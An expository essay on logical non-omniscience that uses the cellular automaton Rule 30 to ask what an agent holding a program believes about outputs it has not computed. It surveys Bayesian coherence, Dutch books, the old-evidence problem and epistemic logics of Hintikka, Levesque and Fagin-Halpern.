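# Possessing a program without knowing its outputs: logical non-omniscience

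## The question, with a program small enough to run by hand

An agent is logically non-omniscient if it does not know everything its own knowledge implies. This is true of every finite agent. For example, the rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, but someone can know the rules without knowing the answer. Philosophers, logicians, probability theorists and computer scientists have all studied the subject, mostly because their standard theories of knowledge and belief describe agents without this limitation.

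Computer programs provide the clearest case. Here, a program is a finite text of instructions that determines exactly one next state for each state of the computation. A program and its starting state together are a *generating program* if running the program produces every state of some world. An agent is a *holder* if it has the full text of the generating program for its world and is certain that the text is correct. The program determines everything that happens in the holder's world, but the holder may still be unable to say what will happen there next week. In what sense does it believe what the program will output? And what can it justifiably believe about outputs it has not computed?

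### Rule 30

Rule 30 operates on a row of cells, endless in both directions, each black (1) or white (0). At each step, a new row replaces the old one. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram writes the rule for a cell's new colour as Xor[p, Or[q, r]], where p, q and r are the current colours of the left neighbour, the cell itself and the right neighbour. OR gives 1 if at least one input is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one input is 1.

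Start from a single black cell. The cell just to its left has a white left neighbour, is white itself and has a black right neighbour, so its new value is 0 XOR (0 OR 1), which is 1. The black cell itself becomes 0 XOR (1 OR 0), again 1. The cell to its right becomes 1 XOR (0 OR 0), also 1, and all the cells further out stay white. In the next row the centre cell has three black cells above it and becomes 1 XOR (1 OR 1), which is 0. A few minutes with a pencil give this much:

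```
row 0         1
row 1        111
row 2       11001
row 3      1101111
```

The centre column so far reads 1, 1, 0, 1, and MathWorld's *Rule 30* continues it with 1, 1, 0, 0.

Running the rule directly for n steps takes on the order of n² cell updates, as Wolfram points out, so finding the centre cell of row 10¹² would take about 10²⁴ updates. At a billion updates a second, that is some 32 million years. Wolfram Science describes how to pack many cells into one machine word and update them all in a single operation, which cuts the time to about half a million years with 64 cells per word. Natal and Al-saadi (2024), in *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition*, compose the rule with itself to build a lookup table that advances the pattern several rows at once. This reduces the time from order n² to order n²/log n, but the table grows fourfold with each extra row it skips.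 By their estimate, a table for 27 rows would fill 4.5 petabytes and would overtake the packed method only after about 60 years of running. Nobody has proved whether a drastically faster method exists.

### Three grades of entailed fact

Premises *entail* a conclusion when they cannot all be true while the conclusion is false. The rule and row 0 together entail the colour of every cell in every row, including those that no one will ever compute. An *entailed fact* is any fact that the generating program determines in this way. All entailed facts are equally determinate, but some are much harder to find out than others.

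Some cells take little work to compute, such as the centre cell of row 3, and this can be true even very far down, as at the right-hand end of row 10¹². The last black cell of any row has only white cells to its right, so the cell diagonally below it to the right becomes 1 XOR (0 OR 0), which is 1. Every row therefore ends in a black cell. The cell just inside that edge becomes its upper-left neighbour XOR 1, so it flips at every step and is white in every even-numbered row after row 0. Row 10¹² therefore ends in 01, and the holder can know this without running the program. Rowland (2006), in *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30*, took this kind of work much further, computing the rightmost 121 nonwhite diagonals down to row 2⁴⁰, slightly beyond a trillion. The method relies on these diagonals repeating. It doesn't help in the middle of the pattern, because the centre cell of row t lies t diagonals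 in from the edge and the periods grow quickly. According to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, the 54th diagonal already takes 4,194,304 rows to repeat.

Other entailed facts are computable but *beyond the agent's budget*. For most agents, the centre cell of row 10¹² is one of them, even though the calculation ends after a known number of steps, each simple enough for a child to carry out. Which facts belong to this grade depends on the agent's budget. A machine capable of 10¹⁸ updates a second would have the answer in twelve days, but a direct run to row 10³⁰ takes 10⁶⁰ updates.

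No finite run can settle some other facts, such as whether the centre column ever starts to repeat for good. Wolfram's team has run it for a billion steps without finding a cycle, and in 2019 he offered a prize for a proof either way, which was still unclaimed in October 2026. A longer run would add little. Wolfram gives the example of a four-colour rule, code 150898, whose centre column looks random for 251 steps and then stays at a single value for at least the next million. He also recalls a case from number theory. A standard estimate of how many primes lie below n exceeds the true count at every n anyone has checked, and Ramanujan believed that it always would, but mathematicians have proved that the pattern fails at some n below 10³¹⁷. A run could not prove that the column repeats for good either, because an observer who had watched a million repetitions still would not know that another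 would follow.

A finite proof can sometimes settle a question that no run of a program can. In 1986 Erica Jen proved that no two columns of Rule 30's pattern can both become periodic, which is a claim about infinitely many rows, though nobody has extended her argument to a single column. Under the Riemann hypothesis, infinitely many zeros of a certain function lie on one line, and no list of checked zeros could have established that. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

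### The halting problem

For one central question of this kind, Alan Turing's 1936 work rules out any general method for finding such arguments. A *Turing machine* is an idealised computer with a finite table of instructions and an endless tape, on which it reads and writes one symbol at a time. If an ordinary program can compute something, some Turing machine can too. Some Turing machines eventually stop, or *halt*, and others run forever.

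The usual modern argument starts by assuming that there is a program H that takes the text of any program, along with any input, and always reports correctly and in finite time whether that program halts on that input. We could then use H to write another program, D. Given the text of a program, D uses H to find out whether that program halts when it receives its own text as input, and then does the opposite: it runs forever if H reports "halts", and halts if H reports "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it halts only if H reported that it runs forever, and runs forever only if H reported that it halts. H is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

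Turing's theorem rules out a single method for deciding whether every program halts, but it doesn't make the question unprovable for any particular program. Anyone who runs a halting program for long enough will see it halt, but running a non-halting program is never enough by itself to establish that it won't stop. No one has proved whether Antihydra, a machine with six states and a fully known table, halts, and Turing's theorem doesn't settle whether a proof exists. A similar limit applies to Rule 30. Wolfram suspects that it is universal, meaning that with a suitable starting row it could carry out any computation. Some questions about its long-run behaviour would then be undecidable, but he adds that universality concerns the existence of suitable starting rows and implies nothing specific about the run from one black cell.

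### Not knowing which program, and not knowing what it outputs

The holder's ignorance is easy to confuse with the more familiar ignorance of which program is running. Suppose an observer watches the rows appear, knowing only that the world runs on one of the 256 rules of Rule 30's type, in which the three cells above fix each new cell. Row 1 is 111, which fits only 16 of the rules. Row 2 leaves two, Rule 30 and Rule 62, which differ only in the cell they put beneath the triple black, white, black. That triple does not occur in rows 0 to 2, so row 3 is the same under both rules. In row 4, the fourth cell from the left is white under Rule 30 and black under Rule 62. After seeing it, the observer knows the program and so is a holder, but is as uncertain as before about the centre cell of row 10¹².

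Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, illustrate the same distinction with a black box. A ball goes in at the top, passes through a complicated machine and drops out of one of two chutes. A reasoner may be unsure which chute the ball will come out of because it does not know which machine is inside. It may also know exactly how the machine is built and still be unsure, because the machine is too complicated to trace through. This second kind of uncertainty is *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about a fact entailed by what the reasoner already knows, rather than about which program is the right one.

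Standard probability theory allows for uncertainty only about which machine is in the box. As Soares and Fallenstein explain, it assumes that a reasoner who knew which machine it was would also know where the ball comes out. This assumption is called *logical omniscience*, the property of believing every logical consequence of what one believes. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of their own environment, illustrates this idealised reasoner with Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold the whole game in his head. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he always knows what a given game will do in response to a given sequence of button presses.

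Real agents do wonder, and they seem able to do it by degrees. A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. In *Logical Uncertainty*, Bloom and Demski ask whether the googolth digit of pi is odd (a googol is 10¹⁰⁰) and observe that 0.5 is the intuitive credence, even though logic has already fixed the answer. The same credence seems natural for the centre cell of row 10¹². Wolfram counts 500,025,038 black cells among the first billion in the column, and a holder who had to bet on the trillionth would do well to treat it much like a coin toss. But unlike someone betting on a coin toss, the holder already has premises that entail the answer. So although 0.5 is the intuitive credence, it is much less obvious what justifies it.

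### Laplace's intelligence

The most famous holder of a program predates the computer. In an 1814 essay, translated into English in 1902 as *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence for which "nothing would be uncertain" and the future would be as open to view as the past. It would know every force in nature and the situation of everything at one instant. It would also have to be "sufficiently vast to submit these data to analysis", a condition readers often overlook. The data alone would not make the future certain, because the intelligence would still have to calculate the future from them.

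Laplace knew how much work the calculations could take, and a page later he gives an example. Edmond Halley had recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same comet, and predicted that it would return around the turn of 1759. To fix the date more closely, Alexis Clairaut had to work out how Jupiter and Saturn had disturbed its path, and only "after immense calculations" did he settle on the beginning of April 1759. The comet came a few weeks earlier, in mid-March. Clairaut had Newton's law and a fair idea of the planets' positions before he started. His data were imperfect, so he was not a holder in the strict sense, but he could get much of what he lacked by doing arithmetic.

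Laplace's account of probability does not clearly cover this kind of ignorance. He writes that probability is relative partly to our ignorance and partly to our knowledge, and by ignorance he means ignorance of "the true causes" of events. He also remarks that in mathematics even the most distant consequences share in the certainty of the principle they come from. That is true once someone has derived the consequences, but Clairaut can't use it to decide how confident to be about April while he is still halfway through the calculation.

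### Three candidate answers

What, then, does the holder of Rule 30 believe about the centre cell of row 10¹²? (Where in the output an observer finds itself is a separate question, which belongs to the study of anthropic reasoning and plays no part in what follows.)

One answer is that the holder believes every consequence of the program. If the cell is black, there is no possible situation in which the program is right and the cell is white, so a holder who is certain of the program has already ruled out white. Several well-developed theories of belief imply this. The drawback is that the holder then believes the cell is black but cannot name its colour when asked and would refuse to bet on it at long odds.

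At the other extreme is the view that the holder believes only the program text until it computes something. This fits what is in the holder's memory, but it implies that a holder who has never thought about row 1 does not believe that its centre cell is black, even though the answer would take a second to find. People ordinarily attribute beliefs more freely than this. Most would agree that a numerate adult believes 40,116 is even, whether or not the question has ever come up.

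The remaining candidate is that the holder believes what it can work out within some limit of time, memory or effort. This gives the intuitive answer for both row 1 and the trillionth row, so it is probably the view most people would choose. But nothing in the example sets that limit. A second of thought seems to fall within it and 32 million years outside it, but twelve days on a very fast machine could count as either, and an agent that bought such a machine would gain a vast number of beliefs without having learned anything. Even with a limit, this view covers only the facts within it. For the rest, the holder still needs a way to arrive at a credence and a reason to trust it.

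## 1950 to 1990: probability theory and the uncomputed digit

Intuitively, the holder's credence that the centre cell of row 10¹² is black should be about 0.5, but the standard axioms of probability rule that number out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. Over the next forty years, Good and several philosophers tried to relax the theory enough to let an agent be uncertain about things it has not worked out.

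### Coherence

P(B) is an agent's credence in a sentence B. Credences are *coherent* if they obey three axioms. No credence is below 0. Every logical truth has credence 1. When two sentences cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their credences. Since "B or not-B" is a logical truth, and B and not-B cannot both be true, P(not-B) must equal 1 − P(B), and no credence can exceed 1.

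Now suppose that A entails B. Then A and not-B cannot both be true, so their credences add:

P(A or not-B) = P(A) + P(not-B) = P(A) + 1 − P(B)

The left-hand side is at most 1, so P(B) must be at least P(A). A coherent agent is at least as confident of a conclusion as of any premise that entails it.

Let A be the sentence that the world runs on Rule 30 from a single black cell. The holder is certain of A, so P(A) = 1. A entails the colour of the centre cell of row 10¹², so the holder's credence that the cell is black must be 1 if it is black and 0 if it is white. The same goes for every other cell, and for whether the centre column eventually becomes periodic. A little doubt about the program hardly helps, because an agent with credence 0.99 in A would still need a credence in black of at least 0.99 or at most 0.01. The axioms give no way to find out which is right, so a holder who cannot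 run the computation can satisfy them only by luck.

The agent needs no premise about the world to derive a digit of pi. Garrabrant and colleagues consider the claim that the 87,653rd digit is a 7. If the claim is true, every sentence entails it, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a coherent agent must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

### Savage's bet

L. J. Savage's 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics* did much to establish the theory of personal probability. In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), he imagined a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, this person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage therefore thought some departures from the theory were sensible. He asked whether allowing for the cost of thinking could improve the theory, and suspected that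 any attempt would lead to paradox, though he could not show this.

Suppose someone offers the holder $10 for naming the colour of the trillionth centre cell. A guess is worth about $5 and the correct answer $10, so the holder should pay up to $5 for the computation. This is ordinary reasoning about the value of information, but it starts from a credence of 0.5, which the axioms forbid. A coherent holder would already be certain of the colour and would pay nothing. The theory therefore can't describe the decision Savage's bettor has to make about whether to compute the digit.

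### Does the bookmaker know the answer?

The best-known argument for coherence is about betting. In it, a credence acts as a price, so an agent with credence 0.6 in a sentence will buy or sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that the agent accepts at its own prices and that together lose it money whatever happens. An agent with credence 0.6 that a cell is black and 0.6 that it is white will pay $1.20 for the two tickets and collect $1, so the bookmaker makes 20 cents without knowing the cell's colour.

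If the holder instead has credence 0.5 in each colour and the cell is white, a bookmaker can sell the holder the ticket on black for 50 cents and never have to pay out. White is the only colour compatible with the program, so the holder loses in every possible state in which the program is right. A side bet covers the states in which it is wrong, since someone certain of the program will bet on it at any odds. By the definition, this is a Dutch book. But if the cell is black, the bookmaker has to buy the ticket instead of selling it. A bookmaker who has not computed the cell doesn't know which to do, and loses 50 cents to the holder by choosing wrongly.

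Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990), notes that the usual argument allows the bookmaker unlimited logical and mathematical skill but no more factual knowledge than the agent has. For the trillionth row, the bookmaker would have to know the result of the whole computation. A bookmaker who had seen how a coin landed could also take money from anyone with credence 0.5 in heads, yet nobody concludes that this credence was irrational. The argument needs a reason to treat the two bookmakers differently.

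Defenders of coherence often reply that the bets only illustrate a defect that the credences have whether or not a bookmaker exists. This reply works well for the agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6, who could find the defect by adding them. But the holder would find nothing wrong with 0.5 until it had computed the cell, however long it examined its credences. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) concludes that the bookmakers need limits too, and requires only that no trader with a fast enough strategy can exploit the agent's prices indefinitely.

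Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane keep the strict definition. In their 2012 paper *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?*, they discuss Savage's digit using a version of Bruno de Finetti's betting game, in which an agent sets a price for a quantity and must buy or sell at that price. A remote digit of pi is the same number in every possible state, so the only coherent price for it is the digit itself. An agent that sets the price at 4.5, the average of the ten digits, is incoherent. To describe how incoherent it is, they propose a *rate of incoherence*, which is the loss a bookmaker could guarantee divided by a measure of the amount at stake. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (2019), they again propose these rates as a guide to uncertainty about mathematics.

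If the measure is the ticket's $1 payout, a credence of 0.5 in black has a rate of 0.5 whichever colour the cell is. A credence of 0.9 has a rate of 0.1 if the cell is black and 0.9 if it is white. An agent that wants to limit its worst case therefore has a reason to choose 0.5, which coherence alone does not provide. But the agent still cannot find out whether a credence of 0.9 has a rate of 0.1 or 0.9 without computing the cell.

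### Probability that changes by thinking

Good's remedy was to let credences change without any new observation. He called such credences *evolving* probabilities, and later *dynamic* ones. In one of his examples, chess players and programs estimate their chances in a position and revise the estimates as they analyse further. Similarly, someone who has the Rule 30 program might start with credence 0.5 that the second cell from the right in row 10¹² is black, then lower it to 0 after working out from the rule that cells in this position alternate in colour from row to row.

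The usual theory gives logically equivalent sentences the same credence. Good required this only for equivalences the agent has already seen. In terms of the three axioms, he dropped the requirement that every logical truth have credence 1 from the start. The agent's credences can then be incoherent at any given moment, but the agent can bring them closer to coherence by thinking.

Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), objects that this leaves too much open. Suppose an agent has credence 0.4 in a hypothesis h and 0.2 in "h and e", and then learns that h entails e. The two credences must now be equal. The agent could lower the first to 0.2, raise the second to 0.4, or raise both to 0.6. Evolving probability gives no reason to prefer any of these, so it does not determine in general whether a logical discovery should make the agent more or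 less confident of h.

Good also had a device for preserving coherence, the Statistician's Stooge, in which an assistant controls what the statistician is told. The assistant might ask about the colour of a cell from a long, apparently random sequence that is about half black, without saying that the sequence comes from Rule 30. The statistician can then give black a probability of 0.5 and remain coherent. Seidenfeld and colleagues object that this violates the principle of total evidence, which requires an agent to use everything it knows. The objection applies here because someone who holds the program knows that the cell comes from Rule 30.

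Ian Hacking went further in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967). Two of the three axioms rely on logical possibility. One gives a sentence credence 1 if its denial is impossible, and the other says that the credences of two sentences add if their conjunction is impossible. Hacking replaced logical possibility in both with *personal possibility*. A sentence is personally possible for someone who does not know it to be false. He therefore no longer required agents to be certain of logical truths they had not recognised, or to follow the addition rule for sentences they had not noticed were incompatible.

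For this to help, a person must be able to know some premises without knowing everything that follows from them. Hacking therefore used a strict sense of "know", which Eells reports as the examiner's view. In this sense, someone can know p, know that p implies q, and know how to draw the inference, but still not know q because they have never drawn it. Hacking also assigned credences to sentences instead of to the propositions they express. Philosophers often treat logically equivalent sentences as expressing a single proposition, and on that view an agent could not believe one and doubt the other.

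On this view the holder's 0.5 is acceptable, since it doesn't know either colour to be wrong. Hacking revised the Dutch book argument to match, requiring that the bookmaker know no more than the agent about logic as well as fact. Eells thinks this standard is too weak. A bookmaker with the same knowledge as the agent won't notice an incoherence the agent has missed, so the agent counts as rational as long as it doesn't know that it is incoherent. A holder who has never spent the half-minute needed to see that the second cell from the right alternates can give it any credence without fault, so Hacking's standard doesn't distinguish that cell from the centre cell.

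### Mercury's orbit

In *Theory and Evidence* (1980), Clark Glymour argued that assuming logical omniscience stops probability theory from describing ordinary scientific reasoning. Until then, one could regard the assumption as a harmless idealisation, like a frictionless plane. Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the Sun, moves forward slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had known this for more than half a century when Albert Einstein showed, in November 1915, that his new theory of gravity accounted for the excess of about 43 arcseconds a century. Physicists took this as strong support for Einstein's theory.

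The philosophers in this debate were *Bayesians*, who say that evidence e supports a hypothesis h if P(h given e) is greater than P(h). P(h given e) is defined as P(h and e) divided by P(e), and it is the credence the agent should have in h after learning e. But Einstein already knew about Mercury, so P(e) was 1. That makes P(h and e) equal to P(h), so P(h given e) also equals P(h). By this definition, nothing a scientist already knows can support a new theory.

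Garber blames the problem on the assumption of logical omniscience. In his view, Einstein's confidence rose because he discovered that the theory entailed the old observation, not because of the observation itself. A logically omniscient physicist could never make such a discovery, because they would see everything that followed from the equations as soon as they considered them. Their initial credence in the theory would already take Mercury's orbit into account. Garber accepts that old evidence adds nothing when a theorist builds a hypothesis specifically to fit it, so the puzzle concerns cases where the theorist discovers the fit later.

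Garber also objects that the usual theory treats two kinds of ignorance unequally. Under the usual theory, an agent can rationally be ignorant of how many volumes the Library of Congress holds, but not of the smallest prime above one million, which is 1,000,003. He sees no reason why the second kind of ignorance should be any worse than the first.

### Entailment as a sentence in its own right

Garber's repair first drops the assumption that an agent's credences must cover one ideal language that can express all of science. He compares the theory to a hand-held calculator. The user enters only the sentences that matter for a given problem, and the calculator treats each as a single unit with no internal structure. If it matters whether h entails e, the user enters "h entails e" as another unit. The possible states are then all the ways of marking these units true or false. In some states,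 "h entails e" is marked false even though it is logically true. A bet against it therefore no longer loses in every state, so an agent can give it a credence strictly between 0 and 1 and still be coherent.

As it stands, nothing connects the new sentence to its meaning. Garber therefore adds a condition, which he labels (K*), for any sentences A and B:

P(A and B and "A entails B") = P(A and "A entails B")

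An agent must give zero credence to the combination of A being true, A entailing B, and B being false. Garber proves that coherent credences can meet this condition and still leave the agent uncertain about entailment, with values strictly between 0 and 1 for every sentence of the form "A entails B", except when A is a tautology and B a contradiction.

He works an example in which the agent is already certain of e and divides its credence like this:

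| | h entails e | h does not entail e |
|---|---|---|
| h is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| h is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The agent's credence in h is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, and its credence that h entails e is also 0.4. When the agent discovers the entailment, it discards the right-hand column and rescales the left to sum to 1, which raises its credence in h to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. The old evidence now supports h because of a logical discovery, which the agent handles exactly as it would an observation.

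But discovering the entailment lowers the credence in h to 0.25 if the table has 0.1 and 0.3 in the top row and 0.3 and 0.3 in the bottom, even though both starting credences are still 0.4 and (K*) still holds. Garber shows that the discovery can raise confidence, but he leaves open whether it should in any given case. He says that historians would need to check whether Einstein and others reasoned this way.

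### Eells's objections

Eells agrees with the general strategy but thinks Garber requires certainty about the wrong set of logical truths. Garber's agent must still be certain of every tautology it can form by joining its basic sentences with "and", "or", "not" and "if", including some far too long for anyone to recognise. But Garber treats a sentence like "for all x, if x is F then x is F" as a single unit, so the agent is free to doubt it, though no competent reasoner would.

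Rule 30 illustrates the objection. The rule uses only OR and XOR, so one could give every cell its own sentence and write out the run to row 10¹² as a formula about some 10²⁴ cells. In that language the colour of the centre cell follows by "and", "or" and "not" alone, so Garber's agent must have credence 0 or 1 that the cell is black. If the language instead treats "the world runs on Rule 30" as a single unit, the same agent may have any credence. The choice of notation therefore changes which credences the agent is allowed, although it doesn't make the cell any easier to compute.

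Eells suggests that a rational agent must recognise simple logical facts but may miss complicated ones, or perhaps that rationality comes in degrees, depending on how complicated a logical fact the agent can recognise. He acknowledges that he has not constructed the measure of complexity this would need.

Eells also asks when discovering an entailment should raise confidence in a theory. Richard Jeffrey had proposed an answer in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* (1983). One of his conditions was that learning merely that a theory implies something about a phenomenon, whether true or false, should not lower the agent's confidence in the theory. Eells gives a case where it must. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in a theory and thinks it equally likely that the theory entails the known fact e and that it entails not-e. If it entails not-e, it is false, so on learning that it entails one or the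 other, the agent can have a credence of at most 0.5. Learning that the theory entails e could still impress this agent a great deal. Eells imagines an investigator who suspects that Einstein's equations make a precise prediction about Mercury, expects the prediction to be wrong, and then does the calculation and finds that it matches.

He doubts that any general rule covers every case. Jeffrey himself had pointed out that a theory of acupuncture would lose credibility if it turned out to entail the correct gravitational red shift (the lengthening of light waves as they travel away from a mass), since it would then probably entail everything and so be inconsistent.

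### Later repairs

Two 2015 papers tried to say more about when the discovery should raise credence in h, and replaced "h entails e" with the looser "h explains e". Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson added a rival theory. They assume that the agent's credence in h would be higher if h alone explained e than if only the rival did or neither did. They also assume that it would be higher if both explained e than if only the rival did, and at least as high as if neither did. Credence in h is then at least as high in every case where h explains e as in any case where it does not, so learning that h explains e raises it. Jan Sprenger instead considered how strongly a scientist would expect e if h were true and if h were false, setting aside that e is already known.

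*Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that the 2015 solutions are either unsound or poorly motivated. In *Putting on the Garber Style?* (2017), Howson rejects the whole Garber-style approach, including Hartmann and Fitelson's version. He defends Roger Rosenkrantz's earlier view that a Bayesian can deal with old evidence without giving up the classical theory.

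A holder's difficulty differs from Einstein's because the holder is already certain of its program, so no discovery about the program's consequences can make it more certain. It lacks a credence for the uncomputed cell, which Garber's condition (K*) does constrain. Let A be the program, with P(A) = 1, and let B be the sentence that the centre cell of row 10¹² is black. By (K*), the credence in B must be at least as high as the credence in "A entails B", and the credence in not-B at least as high as that in "A entails not-B". The holder knows that the program gives the cell exactly one colour, so its credences in the two entailments add up to 1. Its credence that the cell is black must therefore equal its credence that the program makes it black. This constraint is sensible, but a credence of 0.97 satisfies it as well as 0.5 does.

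## 1962 to 1994: logics of knowledge and the consequences an agent misses

Probability theory uses degrees of confidence, but the holder's difficulty also arises in theories where an agent either knows something or does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), G. H. von Wright began the formal study of these theories in 1951, and Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief* gave them the form they still have. Hintikka's theory implies that the holder of Rule 30 knows the colour of every cell. Over the next three decades, logicians and computer scientists tried to change the theory so that it no longer had this implication.

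### Knowledge as ruling things out

A *possible world* is a complete and consistent way for things to be. The encyclopedia's example is Zoe, who can hear her yard but cannot see it. The yard may contain a hen, a dog, both or neither, which makes four possible worlds. The hen always clucks and the dog never barks. When Zoe hears clucking, she can rule out the two worlds without a hen but can't tell the other two apart, so she knows that there is a hen but not whether there is a dog. Hintikka's definition generalises this example. An agent knows a sentence if and only if the sentence is true in every possible world compatible with the agent's information.

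*Closure* is the principle that whoever knows some premises knows whatever follows from them. The definition implies it in three lines:

1. Suppose the agent knows A. Then A is true in every world compatible with its information.
2. Suppose A entails B. Then B is true in every possible world where A is true.
3. So B is true in every world compatible with the agent's information, and the agent knows B.

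Every agent also knows every logical truth, however long, because a logical truth holds in all possible worlds. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience*, calls it absurd that knowing the axioms of arithmetic should mean knowing all the theorems. Weaker forms of closure are harder to object to. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, lists seven closure principles, including the principle that anyone who knows "A and B" knows A. The strongest, closure under entailment, implies the other six.

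The observer who watches Rule 30's rows appear does not know at first which of 256 rules produces them. The observer's information is compatible with one world for each rule, containing that rule's complete pattern, until the first few rows eliminate all but one. From then on, the observer counts as knowing every true sentence about the remaining pattern, including the colour of the centre cell of row 10¹² and whether the centre column ever starts repeating permanently. The theory explains well how the observer identifies the program, but it implies that the observer then has nothing left to learn about the program's output.

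The theory is still useful to people who design networks of computers. As Halpern, Moses and Vardi explain in *Algorithmic Knowledge* (1994), the designer uses "knowledge" to describe what information a machine's state carries, and doesn't assume that the machine can compute anything from it or answer questions about it. The trouble starts when an agent has to act on what it knows. (Whether information that an agent stores but can't use is belief at all is a question that Robert Stalnaker pursued from the late 1970s.)

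### What one can defend

Hintikka noticed in 1962 that his rules had this consequence, but denied that it made them incorrect. According to Jago, Hintikka held that someone can say without contradiction "I know these premises, but for all I know the conclusion is false", even when the premises entail the conclusion. But the statement is *indefensible*, because someone else could show the speaker, by an argument the speaker would accept, that the conclusion follows, and it would then be irrational to persist. The logic therefore describes which denials of knowledge an agent can defend, not what the agent knows.

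Roderick Chisholm objected that the statement may be true, and that any fault lies in the agent's failure to draw the conclusion. Jago adds that defensibility does not match the logic. Some sentences are too long for any physical agent to take in, so no agent would accept an argument involving them, yet the logic still implies that the agent knows what they entail. The two would match only if a denial counted as indefensible whenever a proof exists, whether or not anyone could follow it. But then the claim that agents can't defend denying what their knowledge entails would be true by definition, and would give no reason to think that the rules describe knowledge.

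The two versions differ sharply on the trillionth row. A complete run of Rule 30 is an argument, and the holder would accept each of its roughly 10²⁴ steps, but presenting them all at any ordinary speed would take millions of years. A holder who says it does not know the colour can therefore defend the statement against anyone it is likely to meet under Hintikka's original standard, whereas under the amended standard the statement is indefensible as soon as the holder makes it.

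### Worlds that only look possible

By 1975 Hintikka had changed his mind. In *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*, he called the assumption of logical omniscience "obviously mistaken" and looked for the premise that led to it. He kept the definition of knowledge as truth in every world compatible with the agent's information, but gave up the assumption that all these worlds are logically possible. He argued that people who have not worked out the consequences of what they know must take seriously some options that contain hidden contradictions.

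An *impossible world* is one that breaks the laws of logic. In one such world, Rule 30 holds, row 0 has a single black cell, and the centre cell of row 10¹² has the wrong colour. If this world is compatible with the holder's information, the cell is black in some compatible worlds and white in others, so the holder does not know its colour. The proof of closure fails at line 3, because line 2 guarantees B only in the possible worlds.

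This result matches intuition, but it depends on which impossible worlds the theory admits. A world in which the centre cell of row 1 is white is also impossible, and anyone can see that almost immediately. Hintikka wanted to admit only worlds whose contradictions are too subtle for a competent logician to notice, and he used Veikko Rantala's *urn models* to describe them.

An urn model treats "every" and "some" as instructions to draw individuals from an urn. Checking "everyone admires someone" takes two draws, one for a person and another for someone that person admires. In an ordinary world the urn has the same contents at every draw, but in an urn model the contents can change between draws. Jago gives an example with two individuals, a and b, where both are available for the first two draws but only a is available for the third. No sentence that needs two draws or fewer can reveal the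 change. Someone who thinks only about such sentences could mistake this world for a possible one, and so miss a consequence that shows up only with a third draw.

But the number of draws is a poor measure of how long a computation takes. One can write out the run of Rule 30 cell by cell to row 10¹² without using "every" or "some". Checking this description takes no draws, so in the urn models ordinary logic applies to it and the holder again knows the colour of the trillionth centre cell.

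### Explicit and implicit belief

In 1984 Hector Levesque separated explicit from implicit belief, which Hintikka's logic had combined. An agent's *explicit beliefs* are those it has formed or stored, and its *implicit beliefs* are everything that follows from them. Hintikka's logic suits implicit belief. For explicit belief, Levesque replaced possible worlds with *situations*, in which a sentence can be true, false, both or neither. An agent explicitly believes a sentence if it is true in every situation compatible with the agent's beliefs.

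This changes what the holder must believe about the centre cell of row 1. The holder explicitly believes that the centre cell of row 0 is black and that its left neighbour is white. It also believes the relevant part of the rule: the left neighbour is black, or the centre cell is white, or the cell beneath is black. In a situation where "the left neighbour is black" is both true and false, all three beliefs are true even if "the cell beneath is black" is not. The holder therefore need not explicitly believe that the centre cell of row 1 is black, and the same goes for every cell further down.

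In exchange, Levesque's logic allows a fast test for some beliefs. Halpern and colleagues report that when two sentences are each written as "or" statements joined by "and", a machine can decide whether an agent that explicitly believes the first must also explicitly believe the second, in time that grows only polynomially with their length. Whenever the answer is yes, the first sentence entails the second, but the test misses many entailments, including the one about row 1. *A Logic of Limited Belief for Reasoning with Disjunctive Information* places useful logics of belief between one extreme where an agent believes everything its beliefs entail and another where it believes only the sentences on a given list. For the cells of Rule 30, Levesque's logic is close to the second extreme.

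Kurt Konolige's *A Deduction Model of Belief* (1986) uses neither worlds nor situations. Its agent has a base set of sentences and a set of inference rules, and it believes whatever the rules let it derive from those sentences. The rules may be too weak to derive everything that follows. If the holder has no rule for working out a cell from the three above it, it has no beliefs about row 1. With such a rule, it can derive row 1, then row 2, and so on. The definition does not limit the number of steps, so the holder also has a belief about the colour of the centre cell of row 10¹². Weak rules keep an agent from making certain kinds of inference, but the holder can make each inference easily and would just need to make too many of them.

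### Awareness

In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985), Fagin and Halpern proposed three logics for agents with limited reasoning. One extended Levesque's logic to several agents with beliefs about each other's beliefs. Another treated a single agent as a society of minds, each with its own cluster of beliefs, which could contradict the others. The third used *awareness*, and its 1988 version was the one logicians took up most. Each world in the model has a list of the sentences the agent is aware of there, and the agent explicitly knows a sentence if it knows the sentence implicitly and the sentence is on the list.

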